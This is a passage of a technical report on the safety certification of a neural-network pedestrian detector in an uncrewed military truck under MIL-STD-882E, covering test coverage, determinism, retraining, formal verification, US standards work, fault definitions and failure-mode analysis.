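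A network's weights and biases determine its choices. Suppose a truck brakes whenever a single neuron, the basic unit of a network, outputs a value above 0, and the neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The formula has two branches, one for when x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive and one for when it isn't. The inputs (1, 1) and (0, 0) cover both branches. Because the decision has only one condition, they also satisfy modified condition/decision coverage. Now suppose the weight on x₂ changes from 1 to 3.

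| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output with the correct weight | Output with the weight changed to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |

Coverage is still complete, and the truck still brakes for the first input but not the second. However, it now brakes when it should not at (0, 0.5), which neither test tried. A tester who knew that the output at (1, 1) should be exactly 1 would notice that it is 3, but nobody has an expected value like this for a neuron deep inside a trained network.

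Coverage is even less informative for full-size networks. The program usually runs the same few lines in a loop for thousands of neurons, so one image can execute nearly all of the lines. This is typically true even before training, when the weights are arbitrary, so developers can report full statement coverage for an untrained network.

Researchers have tried to adapt the idea. Mohseni and colleagues mention neuron coverage, which commonly means the share of neurons that at least one test activates, and fuzz testing, which automatically varies inputs to search for failures. Fuzz testing can find real errors, but neuron coverage has the weakness described earlier, because the input (1, 1) activates the example neuron with either weight.

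### Determinism and predictability

When reviewers object that neural networks are nondeterministic, as they often do, they mix up several effects that call for different remedies. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from aerospace, rail and car companies and research institutes, calls learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic, meaning that chance plays a part in them. That describes training well.

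The smallest source of variation between runs is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A chip that adds thousands of products in parallel may combine them in a different order each time, so the network's score can vary slightly. This rarely matters unless the score is very close to the braking threshold. Developers can remove the variation by fixing the order, though this often slows the computation.

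Some models deliberately use randomness to choose their output. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. The truck's detector has no such step. A program that used a language model for route planning could set it to always take the most probable word, which would make its answers repeatable but not necessarily correct.

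Learning in service is far more serious for a safety review, because a network that adjusted its weights after each trip would soon differ from the one that engineers tested. Delseny and colleagues consider only models whose training ends before the system enters service. The truck's program can meet the same condition by freezing the network's weights before the truck enters service.

A frozen network with a fixed order of arithmetic and no random step is deterministic. The same image always gives the same score, so investigators can replay the images from a mishap and reproduce the miss. Reviewers still cannot predict the network's behavior. They could calculate the score for any given image, but they could not say how the network will treat a person carrying a ladder without running it on the image. Reviewers usually object to this unpredictability, and making the arithmetic repeatable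 does not remove it.

### Retraining and underspecification

Training also depends on chance through the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. Training twice on the same data with different seeds produces two different networks. Each may be deterministic, but test results for one do not apply to the other.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications* (Novak, 2021) summarizes experiments in which Google researchers produced 50 versions of one image-recognition model by the same training process. All 50 did well on the usual test, but they performed very differently on stress tests with distorted images. Some that were good at recognizing pixelated images did badly on images with high contrast. The researchers called this problem underspecification, meaning that the same training process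 can produce many different models, and the usual test does not distinguish the good ones from the bad.

An average can hide such a difference. Suppose the truck's network from the earlier dusk example was trained with one seed, and a network trained with a second seed also misses 12 people in the same test set.

| Network | Misses in daylight | Misses at dusk | Overall miss rate | Miss rate with half of encounters at dusk |
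|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 4 | 8 | 0.3 percent | About 2 percent |
| Second seed | 11 | 1 | 0.3 percent | About 0.4 percent |

By the same simplified count, the second network would miss about 0.2 people over a truck's lifetime, while the first would miss one. Developers would have no reason to prefer either network based on the standard test.

Novak reports one remedy that takes a lot of computation: training many models and keeping the one that does best on stress tests. The chosen model's score tends to overstate its performance, because part of its lead is luck, so the program needs fresh images for the final measurement. The remedy also covers only the stresses included in the tests. For a reviewer, a retrained network is therefore new software. Appendix A requires complete regression testing of any updated safety-significant function at indexes 1 to 3, and using the same data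 and settings does not justify skipping it.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves that a requirement holds for every input in a range, rather than testing samples. The example neuron is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose the truck must not brake while both inputs are between 0 and 0.5. With the correct weights, x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the output is 0 everywhere in that range. With the changed weight, the sum can reach 0.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 1, so the proof fails. A verification tool would return a counterexample such as (0, 0.5), exposing the error that the tests missed despite full coverage.

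Larger networks are much harder, because each neuron of this kind can be in one of two states. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Mohseni and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical tools calculate upper and lower limits for each neuron and split the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose.

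The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 experimental networks that recommended turns, each with 300 neurons and five inputs for the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft. One property was that a network must never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved this for all 42 networks they checked. For another property, their tool found an input on which a network gave forbidden advice, which gave the designers a specific case to investigate.

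Tools have improved a great deal since then. Developers have compared them every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition, which reached its sixth edition in 2025 and has included image classifiers with millions of weights. But most of the properties tested for images require only that small changes in pixel brightness not alter the network's answer. Such a proof covers a vast number of images, all of which look like the same photograph to a person. It does not cover the same pedestrian one step to the left, and if the network missed the pedestrian in the original photograph, the proof shows only that it also misses them in the slightly altered versions.

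ACAS Xu suited formal proof because its inputs were quantities that engineers reason about, so they could write "straight ahead and approaching" as limits on angles and speeds. The truck's most important requirement depends on whether a person is in the path, which nobody can write as limits on the brightness of pixels, so the requirement has no form that a tool could check. The same problem stopped the requirements analysis, and faster tools will not solve it.

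A program can sometimes choose a design in which one component's behavior can be proved. Suppose a second, small network uses the lidar's distance reading and the truck's speed to set how hard the truck brakes. Engineers could prove that the network commands full braking whenever the distance reading is below 8 meters and the speed is above walking pace. The proof would cover only the network's response to the readings it receives, so the lidar's accuracy would need separate evidence. Many verification tools also assume exact arithmetic, so the engineers would have to allow for rounding on the truck's chip.

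### What interpretability can add

Interpretability methods are meant to show what a network responds to. Mohseni and colleagues describe one called VisualBackProp, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Its developers applied it to a network trained to steer a car and found that the network had learned to respond to lane markings, road edges and parked vehicles, which is reassuring because it might have relied on something irrelevant. But Mohseni and colleagues caution that nobody has shown such methods to be complete enough for tracing requirements, and that designers mainly use them to improve networks and seldom to support a safety assessment.

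In later work, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*) trained a second model to separate a commercial language model's internal activity into millions of patterns, many of which people could name. When they strengthened individual patterns, the model's answers changed accordingly. This is better evidence than a marked-up image because it tests whether a pattern affects the output. It still falls short of the index 1 task of accounting for every variable, since the patterns reproduce the model's activity only approximately.

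For the truck, interpretability is most useful for finding causes of failure that nobody had listed. Suppose the marked-up images suggest that the network detects soldiers mainly by their reflective vests. Testers can photograph the same people in the same places without vests and count the misses. If the miss rate jumps, engineers can add the reliance on vests to the hazard record as a new causal factor and add images of people without vests to the training set. If it does not, they have ruled out that suspicion, but the network may still depend on some other untested cue.

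## US efforts to write machine-learning guidance for system safety

The only official system safety standard a new program can cite today is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, which has no guidance on machine learning. Edition F still appears to be unpublished in October 2026. On 1 May 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued mandatory safety rules for its test center, Arnold Engineering Development Complex, that still build on edition E's risk levels and order of preference for reducing risk. Several offices have worked on guidance for learned components since at least 2021, but much of what they have made public is in slides and course outlines, so a program has to write much of its own guidance.

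### The revision of the standard

Air Force Materiel Command drafted edition F of MIL-STD-882 in January 2021. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a talk giving his own views, reports that the cover letter called edition E's guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The drafters brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. They had not finished the criticality matrix and criticality index for AI, the two parts that would have mattered most to the truck's program. Without the index, engineers could not tell which of the new tasks the network needed. The letter also attributed the problem to software no longer being deterministic, although a frozen network can be deterministic.

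On 10 February 2021, the Pentagon's standardization officials decided to set up a joint working group, which received its charter on 17 September. Its members come from the services, the Missile Defense Agency and other defense offices. The group could recommend revising MIL-STD-882E, canceling it in favor of a civil standard, or replacing parts of it with references to civil standards. It had to consider civil standards first because federal law requires agencies to use them where that is lawful and practical.

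Hales reports that the group identified 31 candidates and wrote ten conditions, all of which a replacement had to meet. None of the ten mentions machine learning. Only one candidate, SAE International's GEIA-STD-0010, seemed viable enough for a full evaluation, and the group rejected it in December 2022. Among other faults, the standard had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to accept a risk before people were exposed to it.

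In March 2023 the Defense Standardization Council asked the group to do two things before it would decide: ask civil standards bodies whether they would write or adapt a standard for the Department, and list the gaps in edition E. The gap analysis began on 31 May 2023, and the group expected it to take two to three months. In October 2024 DeLuca and Vega, the Pentagon officials responsible for system safety, gave a status briefing titled *MIL-STD-882E*. By then a technical team had listed and prioritized 62 gaps, and voting members had six meetings scheduled to review them. The inquiry to the civil bodies had not yet gone out.

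DeLuca and Vega gave the number of gaps but did not list them, so outsiders cannot tell how many concern machine-learning components. If the working group recommends a revision and the council approves it, the Air Force will prepare edition F in increments and then decide what goes into edition G. Edition F may not contain a full set of machine-learning tasks, because the Air Force could leave the harder ones for G. In November 2025, the Pentagon's OUSD(R&E) page, *System Safety Engineering*, still named edition E as the standard and listed the working group as updating it.

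### Work in the services and in industry

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity funded the sandbox study of delivery robots and the guidelines that Nagy completed in March 2022. Green describes the guidelines as fourteen level-of-rigor tasks covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing, including some on training data. Each task is a set of questions for the developers, and which tasks apply depends on how much confidence the program needs in the function. The guidelines come close to supplying what the 2021 draft of edition F lacked.

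In *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, Miller and Nagy also recommended that the Navy activity consider requiring their analysis of human and machine roles in every submission for certification, and that it re-examine a system whenever its training data changed. They admitted that re-examination was not a long-term solution, and advised against sending new training data to fielded systems until the process was better understood. These are researchers' recommendations, so a Navy program should ask the activity which of them its reviewers now apply.

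*Workforce Development* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) outlines an online course at the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Department's acquisition staff. One lesson covers a criticality index for machine learning, which is not in any issued edition of the standard. Another covers recognizing evidence that developers have completed the AI level-of-rigor tasks. The outline uses the same terms as the Navy guidelines but does not credit them. A handbook on machine-learning system safety was also on the Pentagon's list for fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to *Specialty Engineering Overview* (DeLuca, 2024).

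The Army's effort goes further in that it would change the rules a certifying office applies. The Aviation and Missile Command certifies that equipment is safe before the Army releases it to soldiers. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the command's safety office, Mutuel says current safety requirements are probably not adapted to AI. The office had begun to rewrite the command's software safety policy, Regulation 385-17. The planned topics included datasets, non-developmental items (existing products a program buys), software tools, and credit for meeting civil standards.

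The planned changes for AI covered the whole software process, from the criteria for severity and control to the assessment of defects and later software changes. The office expected requests to release systems whose decisions a person can override, but not yet systems that nobody can override. It was also trying control-structure analysis to find hazards that involve no component failure. This regulation would not apply to the truck, which is a ground vehicle, but the truck's program could reuse the text if the command has issued it. Aircraft programs can also consult an Air Force airworthiness advisory.

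The joint software safety authorities advise the working group and review joint programs. Their reviewers are likely to start from the task tables in the authorities' 2018 guide, even though those tables fit trained networks poorly.

Industry is not far ahead. In October 2024 the machine-learning working group of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body, was presenting its charter and roadmap, according to the conference program (NDIA, 2024). Civil aviation started earlier. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that their joint committee, formed in 2019, published a statement of concerns in 2021 and a taxonomy in 2024. In August 2025 the committee was still preparing its development guideline for aircraft systems that use machine learning.

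### Which documents bind a safety engineer

Congress and Pentagon leaders have issued a good deal of AI policy since late 2024, but little of it covers what a safety engineer should do.

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Courtney (2026) reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. For the truck, the testers would need images that the developer had not trained on, which would make the reported miss rate more credible. But each service's testers still decide how large a sample they want and which statistical methods they accept, so a miss rate that satisfies the Army's testers might not satisfy the Navy's.

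The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write a policy on the security and governance of AI, and section 1513 calls for a security framework. The threats named in section 1512 are deliberate, such as tampering with a model or stealing it. Section 1533, which is nearer to system safety, requires a cross-functional team, due by June 2026, to develop an assessment framework with performance standards and testing procedures. All these duties fall on the Department and affect programs only through the policies it writes.

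Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 is mostly about speed, and makes the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release "a primary procurement criterion". If the truck's program bought a route planner built on a commercial model, it would have a month to complete the full regression testing that each new version needs at indexes 1 to 3. The memorandum also sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Its stated powers appear to let it waive both MIL-STD-882E and the instruction that directs programs to use the standard's method, since neither is a statute, but this does not mean that it has done so.

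| Document | State | Hold on the truck's safety engineer |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 | In force | Binding if the contract cites it; a task binds only if the contract names it |
| Software handbook (2010) and Implementation Guide (2018) | In use | Guidance, unless the contract or a review board requires them |
| Edition F | Draft of 2021, apparently no issued text | None |
| Navy level-of-rigor tasks for AI | Guidelines of 2022 | None, unless the contract names them |
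| Army command Regulation 385-17 | Under revision in 2024 | None for a ground vehicle |
| Manual 5000.101 | Issued December 2024 | Indirect: it binds the testers, who will ask for data |
| Fiscal 2026 authorization act | Law | Indirect, through Department policy |
| January 2026 AI memorandum | In force | Indirect, mainly through the schedule |

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested how well such documents work together. They took an invented AI program and an invented conventional one through the planning phase of the Department's software acquisition process, checking at each decision whether the program could tell from official guidance what to do. The guidance was sufficient for modular delivery and general cybersecurity, but weak or absent on training data, tracing a model to its origins, when to retrain and how to handle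 declining performance. Much of the AI-specific guidance was in supplementary documents, so program offices had to interpret it themselves. The programs were hypothetical, and real offices may get informal help that the exercise could not capture. Still, MIL-STD-882 is not among the 20 principal documents that Lugo and Davis list, so a software manager could work through the list without learning that the standard exists.

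More policy may follow. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in January 2026 the AI assurance web page of the Pentagon's chief AI office still read "coming soon". In June, ExecutiveGov reported on a presidential directive on AI in national security that includes assurance as one of its four pillars.

### Why the work is slow

Consensus takes time, but not necessarily years. The same working group helped the Air Force complete a draft of Change 1 in June 2023, and the Department issued it three months later, though the change was short and had a fixed deadline. The inquiry to civil standards bodies reached final draft in the same month as Change 1 and was still pending 16 months later. Long gaps between editions are also common. MIL-STD-461, the military standard on electromagnetic interference, also comes from the Air Force and a multi-service group. In Compliance Magazine's *MIL-STD-461H* dates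 its latest edition to 17 April 2026, more than ten years after the previous one, even though laboratories have measured interference for decades.

Few people are available to write the guidance. DeLuca's July 2024 organization chart lists a handful of people under system safety at the Pentagon, at least one of them part-time, and the same team also handles civilian harm. The university's planned course on the basics of system safety had no funding in October 2024. Mutuel lists the Army's loss of "corporate" knowledge among the obstacles to modernizing its rules.

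Military documents carry statements that limit who may read them, and neither the 2021 draft nor the gap list is generally available. As a result, people who could help, such as university researchers who know how image classifiers fail, cannot comment on the task table.

The writers also have few fielded cases to learn from. The Navy developed its tasks using imaginary delivery robots, and the Army office based its worked example on missions for a scout aircraft that the Army canceled in February 2024. Such exercises can show that a task is workable, and the Army's revealed missing interfaces. But they can't show whether a task would have caught the error behind a real mishap, which is how many of the older rules were justified. The civil aviation committee has moved at a similar pace without the Pentagon's procedures, so the difficulty of the subject probably explains much of the delay.

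### Test oversight and the case for speed

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote Manual 5000.101, by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The services kept their own test organizations, which run the tests, but these cannot replace the office's role of approving test plans and reporting to Congress independently of the services. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that so small a staff might be unable to oversee critical programs.

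Supporters of faster fielding have a serious argument, because delay can also lead to deaths. The January memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Army's test command has already changed its practice for experimental events. Its safety releases, which let soldiers use equipment in tests, used to expire on a fixed date and cover one unit at one location. The U.S. Army's *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation* says the command's hazard assessments also generally aimed for the lowest possible risk in peacetime. Removing an expiry date may reduce safety only slightly if the equipment and its use stay the same, but that reasoning does not apply to halving the staff who examine test plans.

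For the truck, the argument depends on the miss rate. Suppose that in 100,000 hours of driving, crewed trucks would lose five soldiers to attack and hit nobody. Over the same hours, uncrewed trucks would encounter 1,000 people and miss 3 of them at the reported rate of 0.3 percent, or 20 at the 2 percent expected when half the trips are at dusk. If every miss were fatal, early fielding would result in two fewer deaths at the lower rate and 15 more at the higher one. A commander with good reasons for wanting the truck early still needs testing to find out which rate applies.

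### What the truck's program must write for itself

The contract should cite MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 and name each task the program wants. The program also needs its own text on what work replaces line-by-line inspection for the weights, what the training and test images contain, and which changes require a new test. It can start from the Navy's fourteen tasks and write them into the contract. The program should also agree on sample sizes with its service's testers before anyone collects images.

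The Arnold rules show how much an organization can tailor MIL-STD-882. They have their own level-of-rigor table and treat a Serious software risk as High. They also put the probability of human error in safety-critical work at 0.001 to 0.1, so a hazard whose main mitigation is a human action can be rated no better than probability level C. The truck's program could adopt that last rule to avoid overrating a supervisor's stop button as a mitigation.

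Edition F may also be released during the contract. The new MIL-STD-461H applies only to programs begun after its release. If the Department treats edition F the same way, the truck will stay under edition E unless the program pays to change the contract.

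## Whether a wrong classification is a software fault

The truck's network misses 12 people in its test set, including a soldier crouching at dusk to check a tire. It gives that image a score of 0.31, below the braking threshold of 0.5, so it does not request braking. The image file is intact, the program ran exactly as written, and the weights match the released version. A tester opens the problem-report system, which lists four causes (requirement, design, code and hardware), but none of them plainly fits.

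MIL-STD-882E does not settle whether a wrong classification is a software fault. It uses the words "defect", "deficiency", "fault" and "failure" without defining any of them, so each program has to choose its own meanings.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is a common source for the terms "failure", "error" and "fault". A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so someone has to decide where the cause lies.

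Suppose a programmer sets the truck's lidar stop to 1.2 meters instead of 12. The wrong number is a fault, and it stays dormant until something solid appears between 1.2 and 12 meters away. The program then stores "no obstacle", which is an error, and the truck does not brake, which is a failure. In the case of the crouching soldier, the error is the score of 0.31 and the failure is the missing braking request, so only the fault is in dispute.

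The hazard analysis can go ahead without settling whether a wrong classification is a software fault. Avižienis and colleagues point out that when one component fails, its failure acts as a fault in the surrounding system, so engineers can list "network requests no braking" as a causal factor whatever its cause. The control-structure analysis that Mutuel's Army office was trying out leads to the same entry, because analysts using it look for unsafe control actions, such as a command that is missing when it is needed.

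Engineers also distinguish random hardware failures from systematic ones. A valve breaking from wear or another physical process is a random failure, and engineers can predict its timing only as a probability. A systematic failure follows from the design and recurs under the same conditions until someone changes the design. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, calls for different work on each kind of failure. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) summarizes this work as a development process for finding and removing design errors, plus a probabilistic analysis of failures.

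Missing the soldier is a systematic failure, because the weights are frozen and every truck that carries them will fail on that image. A second copy of the network would therefore add no protection against this failure. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical channels as a defense against physical faults, but call for separately designed channels to defend against design faults that reliably recur. Probability is still useful because chance partly determines whom the truck meets and in what light.

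### Weights, data or an expected error rate

The simplest answer is that the fault is in the weights, since Edition E's definition of software includes computer data and different weights could have produced a higher score. But nobody can identify which weight is wrong. The programmer who typed 1.2 can replace it with the correct value, whereas countless changes to the weights would raise the soldier's score above 0.5, and many of them would lower other people's scores.

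Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, locate faults peculiar to machine learning in the network's layout, the learning algorithm and the training set. The requirement can also be at fault. If a service meets its specification but users still cannot accept it, Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault, though they concede that such failures can be "subjective and disputable". In the soldier's case, engineers can check whether the requirement mentions only people who stand or walk, and whether the training images show nobody crouching. If the requirement covers crouching and the training set has hundreds of good examples, neither is enough to explain the wrong classification.

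Three terms from learning theory suggest what to try next. In that field "error" means a distance from the ideal function, and Delseny and colleagues list three kinds:

- Approximation error is the gap between the ideal detector and the best one that the chosen type of model could represent.
- Estimation error arises because the developers train on a sample and not on every possible image.
- Optimization error arises when training stops short of the best weights for that sample.

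Developers can retrain with another seed, add images of crouching people, use a larger network, or feed the network more detailed images, and see which change helps. If only the last change helps, the likely cause is the decision to shrink each image to 320 pixels across. Avižienis and colleagues classify such decisions as deliberate, nonmalicious faults, which often result from tradeoffs and which people often recognize only after a failure. These experiments need a few hundred similar images, because a single image's score can cross the threshold after retraining for no identifiable reason.

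Another answer is that a wrong classification is part of an expected error rate rather than a fault. Salay and colleagues provide the argument for this view, although they also list places where faults arise. They observe that a learned component is seldom fully correct even on test data, so designers must assume that it will fail periodically. Suppose the truck's contract allows a miss rate of 0.5 percent and the measured rate is 0.3 percent. The network then meets its requirement even though it missed the soldier.

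That argument confuses a failure with a dependability failure, which Avižienis and colleagues define separately. They define a failure by what the system is for, so missing the soldier is a failure even if the specification tolerates some misses. A dependability failure occurs when failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A rate below the limit shows only that the network has avoided a dependability failure. Developers can also use such a rate as an excuse to stop investigating too early. Most of the 12 misses come from the small share of images taken at dusk, so a common cause is likely.

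### Performance limitations in the automotive standards

Carmakers encountered this problem early because their functional safety standard, ISO 26262, defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behavior. A network that runs as designed but misses a pedestrian may not count as malfunctioning.

Salay and colleagues analyzed the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011, and their paper is now mainly of historical interest. They thought failure analysis could stay the same because a fault in a learned component can only produce a wrong output for some input, which is also how most software fails. They saw a deeper problem in the standard's assumption that engineers can fully specify each component. They recommended relaxing that assumption for perception and using partial specifications where possible. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than 9 feet tall would filter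 out some false alarms.

The figure of 40 percent for inapplicable methods is a share of the 34 techniques for individual software units. The standard has 75 software techniques in total. Some of the inapplicable techniques, such as a rule against using one variable name for several purposes, can be dropped without loss.

The standards body dealt with the missed pedestrian in a separate document, ISO/PAS 21448, which became the full standard ISO 21448 in 2022. It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, including those from performance limitations, which are limits on what a function can do even when it works as designed. In the earlier version's process, as Mohseni and colleagues describe it, engineers look for unsafe situations, both known and undiscovered, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, they must modify the function.

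This category fits the crouching soldier well. The developers have to act even if they find no wrong line of code or wrong weight. They treat crouching at dusk as a known unsafe condition, and can improve the network, add a sensor or keep the truck off the road at dusk. The word "limitation" is risky because it sounds like something the buyer has to live with. The category also overlaps with ordinary mistakes. If someone forgot to collect images of crouching people, a fault in development caused the network's performance limitation.

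ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, so a developer has to address all three for the same AI component. Neither document binds a military program unless the contract cites it.

Edition E has less need for a separate category because its definition of a hazard does not require a malfunction. Under its software guidance, analysts should also look for functions that do not respond appropriately to what happens around them, which describes the missed soldier. The gap is in the optional table for rating software problems by the number of remaining safeguards, which applies only to a "defect" in the design or implementation.

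### What depends on the answer

Whether a miss counts as a defect can decide whether the truck is released. Suppose the program forbids release while any safety-critical defect is open, and the network alone controls braking. If each miss is a defect, the table rates all 12 as High because no safeguard remains. At the same miss rate, a test with 40,000 images of people would produce about 120 such defects although the network would be no worse, which would give developers a good reason to test less. If no miss is a defect, the rule would allow the release of a truck that misses 4 percent of people at dusk.

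The distinction also affects what counts as proof of a repair. After correcting the lidar distance, the programmer can repeat the failed test, check the rest of the program and close the report. Repeating the test on the soldier's image proves very little about a retrained network, especially if the developers added that image to the training set. Retraining may also have changed the network's answers on other images. Suppose the retrained network detects 5 of the 12 people the old one missed, but misses 4 whom the old one detected. The number of people missed falls only from 12 to 11, so a report of only the 5 successes would be misleading. The developers need to test the network on new images of people crouching at dusk and compare the old and new results on every image in the test set.

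Whether the contractor has to pay for the repair is a separate matter, which generally depends on whether the product meets the contract's requirements. Under edition E's optional Task 303, the contractor analyzes discrepancy reports from tests for information on hazards. Under Task 304, also optional, it reviews every deficiency report for new hazards or changed risk levels. Neither task obliges the contractor to correct what it finds. If the contract sets only an overall miss rate of 0.5 percent, the contractor can fairly say that the network complies and charge extra for work to improve detection at dusk. If the contract says that the truck "shall detect persons in its path" and gives no rate, every miss is a breach, and no bidder could honestly promise to comply.

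### A rule for logging errors

An Army aviation program should ask Mutuel's office for any text it has written on assessing problem reports for AI. Other programs can write their own rule, such as the one below, which counts errors as rates but keeps the individual cases.

1. Before testing, the program and the contractor divide the test conditions into groups, such as daylight and dusk. For each group they agree on the severity of a wrong output and on the highest acceptable rate.
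2. Testers log every wrong output with its image, score, software version, group and severity.
3. Engineers first rule out an ordinary fault, such as a frozen camera image or the wrong weights file. If they find one, a single case is enough to open a problem report, and normal software rules apply.
4. If they find none, the case counts toward its group's rate. The program opens one report for the whole group when the rate exceeds the limit. It also opens one when several misses share a condition that no group covers, such as crouching.
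5. The program closes the report only when the network meets the limit on fresh images from that group and every other group is still within its own limit.

The results for the truck might look like this, using invented limits. False alarms are rated Marginal because sudden braking could injure the driver behind.

| Group | Severity | Limit | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in path, daylight | Catastrophic | 0.5 percent | 4 of 3,800 (0.1 percent) | Log only |
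| Person in path, dusk | Catastrophic | 0.5 percent | 8 of 200 (4 percent) | Open one report |
| No person in path | Marginal | 2 percent | 60 of 6,000 (1 percent) | Log only |

The crouching soldier is one of the 8 cases in the dusk report. The program can treat the network's weakness at dusk as a single design defect and rate it once in MIL-STD-882E's table. With no other safeguard, the rating is High. The program could still release the truck for daylight use if a reliable safeguard, such as a light sensor that prevents driving at dusk, enforces the restriction.

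The parties have to define the groups before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a contractor could merge dusk with daylight, bring the miss rate back to 0.3 percent, and have nothing to report. Very small groups can make chance misses look like a fault. If the images are independent, a network with a true miss rate of exactly 0.5 percent would miss two or more people in 200 about a quarter of the time, so two misses at dusk would be a reason to collect more images before attributing them to a fault in the network. Eight misses would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 such tests.

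## Finding failure modes and building fault trees

An error log contains only the failures that testers have already seen, so safety engineers also look for failures in advance. Two of their oldest methods are failure modes and effects analysis, which works out what follows if a component fails, and fault tree analysis, which starts from a mishap and traces back the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods still work for the truck if engineers treat the network as a single component.

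### Failure modes at the network's output

A failure modes and effects analysis is a table with one row for each way a component can fail. For a valve, the rows might be "stuck open" and "stuck closed", and the columns give each failure's effect, likely causes, means of detection and remedy. Engineers can divide a pump into seals and bearings and list how each part might fail, but they cannot do the same with the neurons in a neural network because nobody can state what an individual neuron is supposed to do.

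Starting from root causes isn't much better. Nagy and Miller list 31 possible root causes of machine-learning failure, from mislabeled data to hacking, and say a typical weapon has at least 15 functions. Reviewers would have to assess each cause for each function, which makes at least 465 combinations.

The network's output can be wrong in far fewer ways. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), on automated driving, gives five examples: a missed object, a false one, a wrong size or location, a late result and an unreliable confidence estimate. For the truck, a wrong location could mean scoring a person in the path as if they stood beside it. An overconfident network might give an image full of glare a score of 0.02, when a score near the threshold could have made the truck slow down.

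Three completed rows for the truck might look like this.

| Failure mode | Effect and severity | Possible causes | Means of detection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person | Truck does not brake; Catastrophic | Crouching, dusk, dust, mud on the lens | None from the network itself | Lidar stop, lower speed |
| Late result | Truck brakes but still hits the person; Catastrophic | Overheated chip, overloaded processor | Timer on each result | Stop if no result arrives within 0.2 seconds |
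| False person | Sudden stop, and the vehicle behind may hit the truck; Marginal | Shadow, poster, road sign | Lidar reports a clear path | Longer following distance |

The detection column differs most from a hardware analysis. A simple timer can catch a late result, but object detectors can miss pedestrians and workers without giving any warning, as Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch note in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026).

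*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) suggests that engineers can always add a row for an "unknown failure mode". For the truck, they could fill in that row by checking whether the lidar stop would still work if the network failed for a reason nobody had listed.

Engineers also have to define each failure mode precisely, because many wrong outputs are harmless. *The missing link* (2021) points out that missing a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while missing a distant one may not matter. Missing a vehicle in a single image rarely matters either. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash.

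Suppose the truck's camera takes 10 images a second. At 8 meters per second, it takes about 40 images of a person between 40 meters away, where the network normally requests braking, and 8 meters away, the last point at which braking helps. If the misses were independent, the network would almost never miss all 40. But the images are only 0.8 meters apart, and a person crouching in one is usually crouching in the next. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that images taken less than a meter apart are probably highly correlated. For the first row, engineers therefore need the share of *encounters* in which the network requests braking too late or never, and they cannot calculate it from the miss rate per image.

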